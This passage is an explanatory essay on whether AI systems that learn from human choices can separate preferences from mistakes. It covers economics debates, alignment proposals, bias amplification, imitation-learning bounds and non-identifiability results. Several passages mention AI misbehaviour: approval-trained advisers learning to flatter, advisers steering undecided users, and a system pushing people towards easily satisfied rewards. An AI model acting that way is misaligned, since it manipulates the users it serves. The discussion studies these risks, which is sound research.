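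Bernheim thinks the economist can still discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. He thinks this involves no inner agent, because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. Sugden grants that this may be fine for Norma, who forgot which fruit was in the yellow box, but not for Bernheim's experiment on compound interest. In that experiment, if people failed a test on the subject, the economist discarded how they valued an investment described by its growth rate and relied instead on how they valued a promise of the same final payment.

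Sugden objects that a growth rate and a final payment describe the same investment in two ways, like two languages, and neither is more correct. Someone with no training in finance may value an investment that grows at, say, 6% a day without forming any belief about the final payment, so there may be no false belief to correct. In that case, Sugden says, the economist is condemning an everyday decision because the person lacks some textbook mathematics. According to Sugden, Bernheim answers that the method assumes only that people care about how much they pay now and how much they receive later. Sugden replies that it is equally true that they care about the rate of return.

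Bernheim's argument seems stronger in this example. People spend dollars, so a woman who expects $19 from an investment that pays $24 is wrong about something that matters to her. But Sugden is right that this depends on her having some figure in mind, which an observer would have to ask her about. Their disagreement is narrower than the talk of inner agents suggests. Neither argument helps with the snack at four o'clock, where the person may have every fact right.

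Bernheim also points out that an economy either meets Sugden's formal criterion or fails it, so the criterion cannot rank two economies that both fail. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension that compares what groups of people could achieve by trading with one another. If two neighbouring economies remove the barriers between them, opportunity in this sense increases, even if the change in prices leaves some individuals with fewer options. The extension would not help a developer choose between two assistants that leave every option open but steer people towards different options.

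### Two positions in between

Thoma accepts much of the critique but defends Bernheim and Rangel. Sugden quotes Thoma's proposal to treat latent preferences as those a person *would* reach through ideal, well-informed reasoning that starts from what they care about now, so the preferences need not already be hidden inside the person. Sugden answers that what people care about also shifts with the context, and that this dependence "goes all the way down". One of Thoma's own examples seems to support Sugden. Thoma reports choices between full-fat and skimmed milk at the office that depend on the coffee machine's default setting, or on a recent reminder to live more healthily. The default may affect only the choice, but the reminder plausibly changes how much health matters to the person at that moment, and so changes where the ideal reasoning would start. Thoma's proposal works well enough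 for Maryanne, who has been a vegetarian for years.

Hausman once endorsed purification, and later disputed that Sunstein and Thaler were committed to an inner agent. He now accepts that they were, and proposes to do without one. He would instead identify mistakes by rules of thumb about what is good for most people. He describes a friend, Mary, who is nearly diabetic and took two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party. She knew what was in it and what it could do to her, and regretted it the next morning. Hausman calls this a mistake because anyone could have expected it to harm her, and sees no need to say that her true self wanted to abstain.

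Such rules are too rough to justify forcing anyone to do anything, but Hausman thinks they justify putting the fruit at the front of the cafeteria counter, since people who want cake can still take it. The kitchen assistant would likewise offer the fruit first and keep the snack in the cupboard.

One of Hausman's rules is that mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit, which someone who loves mousse would dispute. The rules also describe people in general, while an assistant serves one person and may know a great deal about them. Still, a developer who follows Hausman states openly that the standard comes from outside the user, whereas one who claims to have recovered the user's true preference may be using an outside standard without noticing.

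### Norms for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a parallel argument about AI. They object to treating preferences as the basic thing a system should learn and satisfy, because people construct preferences out of reasons and values, such as health, honesty or beauty. A reward function can record that someone ranks the fruit above the snack, but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want when faced with new options.

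They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, then weighs those values against one another as far as possible, and then acts. In the snack case, the fruit is better for health and the snack is better for pleasure, and the person may weigh health against pleasure differently at noon and at four. Sometimes the second stage produces no ranking, which a single reward function cannot represent.

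Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning can work for narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, where people weigh quality against cost. The shoppers who swapped items at the door suggest that even buying groceries is not always such a task.

For broader systems, they propose norms that suit the system's role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant, without presuming to know what the user values. When options are hard to compare, it would help the user make an informed choice without favouring any of them. It would respect the user's deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and avoid manipulating the user or harming others. They add that developers already do something like this in RLHF, because human raters usually judge whether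 an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

This is sensible advice for an assistant that does not know which food to serve. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and the clause about deeper values again raises the question of whether last week's order expresses the person's values or was only a passing resolution. A good assistant might hold back the snack in the first case but would hand it over in the second.

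Kanwal and Tran make a different complaint, about the field in general. They say most researchers ask which values a system should aim at and neglect how months of using the system change people's values. They would make that influence the main thing to control, so that people's preferences develop without manipulation and in ways they endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do discuss manipulation, but they concede that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate. Kanwal and Tran's test, endorsement on reflection, assumes that reflection would give an answer, which SuperReasoner puts in doubt.

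*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a larger group, proposes "thick models of value", which would store values in a structured form that separates them from addictions, fads and social pressure. For example, an assistant asked about health might establish that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues also criticise economists who discard choices made under suspect conditions, arguing that deciding which conditions are suspect requires judgments about human flourishing that no preference data contain. Their own approach also needs such judgments, since someone must decide what counts as a value, and they acknowledge this. They describe the work as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

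### An adviser that helps people decide

Ludwig and colleagues also want to leave the choice with the person, but they still give the algorithm a target. They think it should help people reach "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls and use for a person's considered choice (D\* in their notation). The algorithm can do much of the considering for the person.

Some of this help is easy to defend, such as making a court summons clearer, because few people would want to risk an arrest warrant over a form they didn't understand. In one set of data from New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for a low-level offence failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, and failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, which produced a clear summary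 in seconds.

Ludwig and colleagues' main example is harder to judge. It is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme in which workers commit part of their future pay rises to savings. When its designers first tried it, they offered 315 employees a meeting with an investment consultant, and 286 (91%) wanted the advice. Of those who met the consultant, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16% made no increase. Ludwig and colleagues take this as a sign that people welcome help and that the right answer differs between them, whereas a default would have pushed everyone the same way.

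Besides informing the workers, the consultant helped to decide what they considered, though the advice was probably good. The planning software usually recommended the largest contribution the rules allowed, and the consultant had found that an average worker who saw this figure "shuts down and does nothing". So the consultant first asked how much more each worker was willing to save. If the answer was five percentage points or less, the consultant capped the recommended increase at five points.

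The 56% also resemble the people who order fruit a week ahead, because a promise to save out of the next pay rise costs nothing today. The promise may show what these workers wanted on full consideration, or only that they found a future sacrifice easy to promise. The figures don't show which, because nobody measured D\*.

Ludwig and colleagues recognise that they need such a measure, and it is mainly for this purpose that they test whether users change their choice when they see further suggestions. The developer would also try new framings and persuasive tactics, and might in some circumstances treat a stable choice as the user's considered judgment. They call this test imperfect. They also suggest using what psychologists know about particular errors. For example, a doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row is probably further from a considered diagnosis than one who has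 seen a mixture.

A persuasive adviser can also produce stable choices, which is a problem for the stability test. Hausman notes that people may be equally satisfied whichever way someone nudges them. Similarly, in the experiments that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing an option tended to make people value it more, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. An AI adviser could talk an undecided person into either food and leave them content with it. The risk is greater if its developers trained it on users' approval, which can teach a model to flatter.

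Suppose a developer randomly assigns 200 undecided people to two advisers, 100 to each. After talking to their adviser, 80 people in the first group choose fruit, compared with 30 in the second. In both groups, 95% keep their choice under every new framing, so both advisers pass the stability test. But if the groups are comparable, at least half of these people would have chosen differently with the other adviser. For each of them, at most one of the two stable choices can be the considered one.

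A stricter test would therefore be to check whether people who started with different advisers end up choosing the same things. Agreement would still not prove that the choices are good, since both advisers could share a false belief about nutrition. Persistent disagreement would be harder to interpret, because one adviser may have misled people, or these people may, like SuperReasoner, have no considered judgment about the snack and the fruit.

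## When copying passes on human mistakes

Someone who doubts that people have hidden preferences can still accept that a misread label or a missed tumour is a mistake. Whether a system that copies people will repeat such mistakes depends first on whether human errors are random or biased in one direction. People who favour copying usually need the errors to be random, while those who favour inference usually suspect they are biased.

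### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose eleven people face the same choice, and each independently gets it right with probability 0.75. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) · 0.75ᵏ · 0.25¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.966, summing from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of eleven. So the majority is right 96.6% of the time. If each person is instead *wrong* with probability 0.75, the same sum gives the chance that the majority is wrong, which is again 96.6%. A system that outputs the most common human action in effect takes this vote, so it removes noise and hardens systematic mistakes.

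Not every copying system takes the vote. Behaviour cloning in its plain form reproduces the proportions in its data. But developers often make a trained model favour its likelier outputs, using a setting called temperature. In the usual version, the system raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and near 0 the system always gives the most common answer. For the person who takes the snack on three afternoons in four, this works out as follows:

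| Temperature | Afternoons on which the assistant serves the snack | Wrong if the considered choice is fruit | Wrong if the considered choice is the snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the person) | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 1.2% |

Lowering the temperature helps if the occasional piece of fruit was a slip, and does harm if the snack was.

Real errors are often in between, because some situations mislead nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. Suppose people are right 90% of the time in four situations out of five, and 15% of the time in the fifth. On average they are still right 75% of the time. But the majority of eleven is now right only 80% of the time, because it is almost always right in the easy situations and almost always wrong in the misleading one. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that copying is safe. The developer needs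 to know whether people are usually right in each kind of situation.

### Chess players who blunder differently

Chess is a clean test because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in text records of games from the website Lichess, with no reward for good moves. Models trained only on games by players rated below 1000 or below 1300 played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

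This happened only at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting it could not have happened at a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a perfect copy chooses each move as often as the players did on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's result.

Lowering the temperature nearly to 0 raised the weakest model's chance of winning from a given position only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, though in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

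The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. If so, many 1500 players miss the same strong moves, and a vote among them would not select those moves. As evidence, they report that moves varied less in the data with the higher rating ceiling. They compared only three datasets, and only positions that occurred over a hundred times, so the explanation is plausible but far from settled.

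A follow-up tested the idea with controlled errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, even though most experts were wrong about any given fact, because there were many possible wrong answers. If 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are split among dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common. If 30 of those 80 shared one misconception, that would be the most common answer instead.

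Abreu and colleagues think that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions. They describe a second way a model can outperform the people it copies: people may write more about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model can learn law mainly from lawyers, whatever everyone else believes. With records of consumption, the opposite may well be true, and the worse guides may leave more records. Someone who buys sweets every day leaves 365 records a year, while someone who buys them once a month leaves 12. A system that pools these records will learn about sweets mostly from the daily buyer, who may or may not be the better guide.

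### Rushed choices and a social media feed

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues provide the best evidence that copying behaviour passes on human bias. They study the tendency to favour one's own group, which psychologists find is stronger in snap decisions than in slow ones.

In the first experiment, 981 people each picked four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The experimenters randomly assigned the strangers names that signal race and gender, so a name carried no information about the film. In half of the design, they rushed people by giving them five minutes on a clock that counted in milliseconds. In the other half, they gave people fifteen minutes and told them this was plenty. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested their own group, while people in a rush were 3.1 points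 more likely.

Agan and colleagues then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of new users. The first placed own-group recommendations 2.7 slots higher than the others, and the second about 1 slot higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' own choices showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, but the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 slots after training on rushed choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Part of the reason is that people's choices vary because of many factors not captured in an algorithm's data. Averaging over similar people and films removes much of that variation, which makes slight favouritism easier to detect.

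Ranking also magnifies the bias. Suppose ten films differ only in the name attached, and five have a predicted click rate of 19.2% while the other five have 17.8%. An algorithm that sorts by predicted clicks puts the first five in slots 1 to 5 and the others in slots 6 to 10, so a difference of 1.4 percentage points becomes a gap of five slots. A majority vote also magnifies bias, but only when people are wrong most of the time. With ranking, a slight bias is enough if little else separates the options.

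In the second experiment, rushing did not increase favouritism in people's own choices, which weakens the case in one respect. The estimates were imprecise, so this could be chance, but the evidence that hurry makes people more biased comes mainly from the first experiment.

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's algorithms for News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, users said they put more thought into adding a friend than into reacting to a post. The researchers asked 662 American users to rate how much they wanted to see each of the friends' posts among the first 60 items in their feed. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher. The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap in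 News Feed was 1.11 slots. They detected none in friend suggestions there, but with only 200 users they could not rule out a moderate one.

Users did not rate posts by their own group more highly, so by their own account they didn't want this favouritism. Some may have hidden a preference out of politeness, but nobody in a sample of 50 guessed that the study was about race. A more serious problem is that the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people choose, and outsiders can't see how either works. For instance, News Feed may favour close friends, who are more often of the same race. The pattern remained when Agan and colleagues excluded family members, but close friends who are not relatives could still explain some of it. The experiment shows that hurried choices can produce this kind of bias in an algorithm, and the audit found a similar bias on a platform with billions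 of users. Hurried choices probably contribute to the platform's bias, but this has not been proven.

Users may add to a feed algorithm's bias towards their own group. For a subset of American users, 44.7% of the ten posts they rated highest came from their own group. The share was 50.5% among the first ten posts in their feed and 59.9% among the ten posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the algorithm shows less from the other group, and people then pass over some of what it does show. If the platform trains the next version on those reactions, the training data will favour users' own group more than their ratings did.

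### Radiologists, umpires and what the copier can see

Experts make mistakes of both kinds. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have a physical ground truth. They cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Radiologists may also commit the gambler's fallacy and expect a positive X-ray after several negative ones. When researchers superimposed a gorilla on an X-ray, a large share of radiologists missed it.

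Kleinberg and Mullainathan seem to overstate the problem when they say that an algorithm which predicts diagnoses will automate all of these biases. If tiredness raises the error rate on a type of image from 4% to 5%, the most common diagnosis is still the right one. The gambler's fallacy sways a diagnosis according to which patients came before, which normally has nothing to do with the image. A system that sees only images will find similar ones diagnosed after many different sequences of patients, so much of the effect should average out. (Some will remain if, say, runs of negatives are far more common than runs of positives.) But if most radiologists overlook something for the same reason, as with the gorilla, the system will learn from their records to overlook it too.

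Giving a copying system more information can make it reproduce more human mistakes. If its inputs include the previous patients' diagnoses, it can learn to predict when the gambler's fallacy will affect a radiologist's diagnosis, and will then reproduce the error. A developer could use the same information to estimate the effect and remove it, which is why Kleinberg and Mullainathan regret that developers typically don't record how long a radiologist has been working.

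Baseball umpires make a kind of error that copying would preserve. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a robot umpire that learns from these calls. At a corner of the rectangle, where most umpires call a ball, a robot that gives the most common call would wrongly call a ball every time. The error depends on where the pitch goes, which the robot has to use to make its calls, so no amount of data from umpires would remove it, but following the rule book would.

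These examples are mostly evidence about people. The robot umpire is hypothetical, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that they have little direct evidence of what happens when developers automate experts. Their one empirical example is algorithms for detecting knee pain, which usually learn from clinicians' judgments instead of patients' pain. Emma Pierson and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients.

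### Language models and human-like answers

Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so their answers should show which human errors cancel out in a very large crowd. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen questions from psychology experiments, a hundred times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgments of probability.

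One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first part and gamble in the second.

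Larger or newer models answered the belief questions more rationally. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten mostly right, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On the preference questions, larger or newer models gave more human-like answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus, the largest, to four. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that more data and computing power help a model work out statistical facts, while training on human feedback makes its preferences more human-like. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs.

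All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and studies of later models show that not all of them fit the pattern. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to maximising the expected payoff and were unaffected by whether the options were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, slightly more human-like, and sensitive to wording. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Such training rewards correct answers whether or not people would give them, so it can counteract errors that a model has learned from people.

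Models that answer without reasoning can be very sensitive to wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six such models a choice between a sure option and a gamble. One scenario described the sure option either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die, which is the same outcome. Across scenarios, the models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when it was described in terms of losses.

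But reasoning doesn't always reduce these biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on management decisions designed to trigger six biases. Reasoning models were no less biased than non-reasoning ones, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, appeared in the same direction as in people. Framing moved the models' answers in the opposite direction to people's. The estimates are rough, with five questions per bias, but a reversed bias is hard to explain as copying what most people do. The two studies may disagree because Ge and colleagues used gambles with payoffs that a model can calculate, while many management decisions have nothing to calculate.

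Models can also pick up a mistake from people who are warning against it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 reports of experiments on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Some reports were abstracts of scientific papers that describe this as a bias. The models' own choices became more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect. The models were told to answer using only the information provided, so they may partly have been following instructions, and text in a prompt may not work like text in training. Still, a model that learns to copy people from everything they write will also learn from their descriptions of behaviour, which can be wrong. Yechiam and Tarabeih note that researchers now dispute whether people are loss-averse on average.

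### Which of these answers are mistakes

Almost anyone would count a wrong answer to a belief question as a mistake. Someone who misjudges a probability wants to judge it correctly and would usually accept the correction. On such questions, the larger models Bini and colleagues tested were less prone to common human errors, so the copying of plain factual mistakes may be a shrinking problem.

The preference questions are harder to interpret. If someone takes the sure $1,500 under one description and gambles under the other, the two choices can't both fit a single strict ranking of the final amounts, but they don't show which one departs from it. The person might defend both choices by saying that losing $500 feels worse than not winning it. If that feeling counts towards welfare, the assistant should take it into account. Chandramouli and Gernand avoid the problem by treating the safe choice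 as a preference and making no claim about which option is better.

In the two-part question, Bini and colleagues classify an answer as rational if the model takes the sure amount both times. They would classify gambling both times as "other", even though their standard, expected utility theory, permits a consistent taste for risk. A drop in "rational" answers to preference questions therefore means that the models moved away from one consistent attitude to risk, usually towards the inconsistent one that most people show. It does not always mean that they made more mistakes.

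### Errors of the copier's own

A copy can also fail where the people it learned from did well. Its own errors need separating from theirs, because the remedies differ.

Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. One day it steers slightly too far towards the kerb. The driver never did this, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover, and the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the copier picks the wrong action with probability e at each step of a task with H steps, and each step is worth at most 1, then

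loss ≤ roughly min(H, e · H²)

The loss can grow with the square of the task's length because an error at one step can spoil all the steps after it, and a longer task has both more chances for error and more steps left to spoil. If a copier has an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 steps' worth of reward on average over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. If each error spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

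*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports Ross and Bagnell's finding that nobody can improve on this relationship for behaviour cloning in general. According to the 2020 paper, even methods that ask the expert what to do along the way cannot beat it in the worst case. For an expert of this kind, the expected loss is at most about |S| · H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves this bound, but a task twice as long needs four times as many to keep the same bound. More demonstrations do not remove systematic human mistakes, because a copier with unlimited demonstrations would still reproduce all of them, even though it added no errors of its own.

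A developer can often tell whether a system copied a human mistake or failed to copy people correctly by comparing its action with what people did in the same recorded situation. If the actions differ, the error is probably the system's. If they match and the result is bad, the error came from the people.

Sometimes a copier goes wrong because it treats sensible behaviour as noise. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues note that standard methods assume experts who maximise their average return and act only on the present situation. Real people care about risk and take past events into account, and Muni and colleagues show that standard methods do not capture all of the policies that are best for such people.

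Suppose a courier needs $100 by the end of the evening for rent. The last two jobs on offer are a safe one that pays $10 and a risky one with a 20% chance of paying $50. Both are worth $10 on average. The courier takes the safe job with $90 in hand and the risky one with $50 in hand. Neither choice is a mistake, because each gives the best chance of making the rent. Suppose also that the courier takes the safe job on seven evenings in ten, and a system learns to copy these choices from the two offers alone. If it always gives the most common answer, it will take the safe job every time and miss the rent whenever the courier has only $50.

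### When different errors help

If the person makes the final decision, an assistant that shares the person's errors may be less useful than one that makes different errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that narrow a long list of options to a short one. A person who imperfectly understands their own preferences then chooses from the short list. The paper shows that people can gain more from a misaligned algorithm that makes different mistakes than from an aligned one.

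For example, suppose the fruit is worth 10 to the person, the snack 6 and the stale crackers 1, and the kitchen assistant is allowed to put out only two of the three. The person takes the snack over the fruit 75% of the time, and never takes the crackers if there is anything else.

| How the assistant ranks the foods | What it puts out | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| By how often the person chose them | Snack and fruit | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 |
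| Wrongly puts the snack below the crackers | Fruit and crackers | 10 |
| Wrongly puts the fruit below the crackers | Snack and crackers | 6 |

The person does best with the second assistant, even though it is wrong about the snack, because its error removes the option that leads to the person's own error. The third assistant is equally wrong and does harm, so the result gives no reason to prefer misaligned assistants in general. It does show that an assistant's resemblance to the user is a poor measure of how much it helps, and a copying assistant is trained to resemble the user.

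### Conditions under which a mistake gets through

Copying is likely to pass on a human mistake if one or more of these conditions holds:

- The system reproduces people's choices in proportion. Every mistake then gets through about as often as people made it, including random ones.
- The system gives the most common answer, and in situations of that kind the mistake is more common than the right choice.
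- The system sorts options by how likely people are to choose them, and the options are otherwise similar. A slight lean can then decide the order.
- The mistake depends on something the system can observe, like the position of a pitch, or is the same everywhere. A mistake that depends on something unrelated to the system's inputs tends to average out.
- The records come mostly from conditions in which people choose badly, such as haste, or from the people who make the mistake most often.
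- Nothing else in training rewards the right answer. A rule book or a calculable payoff can correct what copying has taught, but there is no equivalent for the snack and the fruit.

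## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from mistakes

To stop a system from repeating people's mistakes, a developer first has to identify them. A biopsy can show that a radiologist missed a tumour, and the rule book shows when an umpire got a call wrong. But with the snack and the fruit, the developer has only the person's choices. Closely related results in economics and machine learning show that choices alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. An observer also has to assume something that the choices cannot confirm.

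### Different preferences behind the same choices

The economists' version appears in the 2008 lecture in which Bernheim gave his three reasons for deferring to choice. He treats choices as the joint product of preferences, which rank the options, and a decision process, which turns the ranking into a choice. An observer who knows the process can work backwards from the choices to the preferences, as Kőszegi and Rabin do with their coin bettor. An observer who doesn't know it can match the same choices with very different preferences. Suppose Norma always takes an apple over a pear and a pear over a banana:

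| Decision process | Preferences that fit her choices |
|---|---|
| She picks the option she ranks highest | Apple, then pear, then banana |
| She picks the option she ranks lowest | Banana, then pear, then apple |
| She follows a habit unrelated to her preferences | Any ranking at all |

Norma's choices are consistent, so the problem arises even for people who never contradict themselves. Bernheim says that unless we rule out the possibility that someone always picks the worst option, we can't tell good from bad.

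He grants that such processes are contrived and that most readers will happily dismiss them. But he asks how to decide which processes deserve consideration, since choices cannot provide a basis for deciding. Some troublesome processes, though, are quite plausible. The economists Green and Hojman model a person as a collection of motives that settle each choice by something like a vote. If the person always takes x over y, most of the motives favour x. But two motives that each gain 1 from x could outvote a third that loses 5, and the person might then be better off with y.

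### Six readings of one pattern of impatience

Bernheim's main illustration is a standard model of impatience in which people count benefits today in full and all later benefits at a fraction β of their value. (The model also has an ordinary discount rate, δ, which we can ignore here.) In Read and van Leeuwen's food example, where people order the healthy option and then take the unhealthy one, β is a half. (The healthy option yields 25 at once and 200 later, the unhealthy one 100 and 100.)

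Bernheim describes six readings of this model. All six predict the same choices, but they lead to different conclusions about welfare. The table applies five of them to the food example:

| Reading | What matters to the person | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias: one self, who gives the present too much weight by mistake | Benefits count equally whenever they arrive: 225 for healthy, 200 for unhealthy | Healthy |
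| Future bias: one self, who gives the distant future too much weight by mistake | Each period of delay halves a benefit: 125 for healthy, 150 for unhealthy | Unhealthy |
| A patient planner bargains with a doer who cares only about the present | The planner gets 225 or 200, the doer 25 or 100 | They disagree |
| A separate self exists at each date | The self who orders prefers healthy, the self who eats prefers unhealthy | They disagree |
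| Temptation: one self, whose well-being also depends on what else was on offer | Eating well without having to resist anything | Healthy, with the other kept out of reach |

In the sixth reading, the person has a separate self at every point in a decision tree instead of at every date. Geir Asheim has shown that this change leads to very different conclusions.

Future bias is the least familiar reading. When the person orders in advance, the food is one period away and its later benefits are two periods away. If each period of delay really halves a benefit, they should give the immediate benefits half weight and the later ones quarter weight, which favours the unhealthy option by 75 to 62.5. Anxiety about the distant future makes them give the later benefits half weight as well, so they order the healthy option by mistake. The present-bias reading instead treats the on-the-spot choice as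 the mistake.

Explanations based on present bias and future bias can make identical predictions. Economists often defend a model by testing it, but if the model of impatience passed every test, believers in either bias could cite that success. Bernheim concludes that passing tests based on choices does not show that a model's account of welfare is right. Brain scans have a similar limitation. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, but a scan doesn't show which region is causing the mistake.

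### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result for inverse reinforcement learning. They use three objects:

- A policy π lists what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the person's biases as well as their good sense.

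A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes this true. The proof uses the planner that outputs π for every reward function, including R.

So if the observer knows nothing about the planner, even a complete record of the person's behaviour does not rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any system. Suppose the right food is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An assistant that always serves fruit loses 1 if the snack was right. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 0.5, and no other policy has a lower worst case.

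Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial. Scientists face this kind of problem all the time, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The more surprising part of the paper shows that this does not help. It measures the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both, and considers three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

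| Planner | Reward | What an assistant that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for everything else | Copy the person exactly |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for everything else | Avoid whatever the person does |

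All three are nearly as simple as an explanation can be, for the following reason:

1. Take the shortest program that describes any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour.
2. A short extra instruction applies p to R, which produces π.
3. A few more lines turn π into any of the three absurd pairs.
4. So each absurd pair needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest one.

A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot even separate a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward the way p treats its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the true explanation is that someone pursues their goals fairly well, then the explanation that they pursue the opposite goals fairly badly fits their behaviour equally well and is only a couple of minus signs longer.

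Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right explanation must be longer than the absurd ones, but they state this only as a conjecture, and none of the above proves it. A sensible account of a person has to include the size of each bias, and biases can be oddly specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A proof would require a formal definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

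The result also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the right pair the shortest description, but its designer would already have to know the right pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out the three pairs in the table, but it still allows a combination that uses one absurd pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

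The problem is a practical one for a system that influences people. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advert and the person buys the product. They may want the product, or the advert may have controlled their behaviour without changing what they want. Both explanations fit the purchase, but the advert counts as a success only under the first. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system unsure which explanation is right may have an incentive to push people to behave as if their reward were one that is easy to satisfy.

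### Unlimited data

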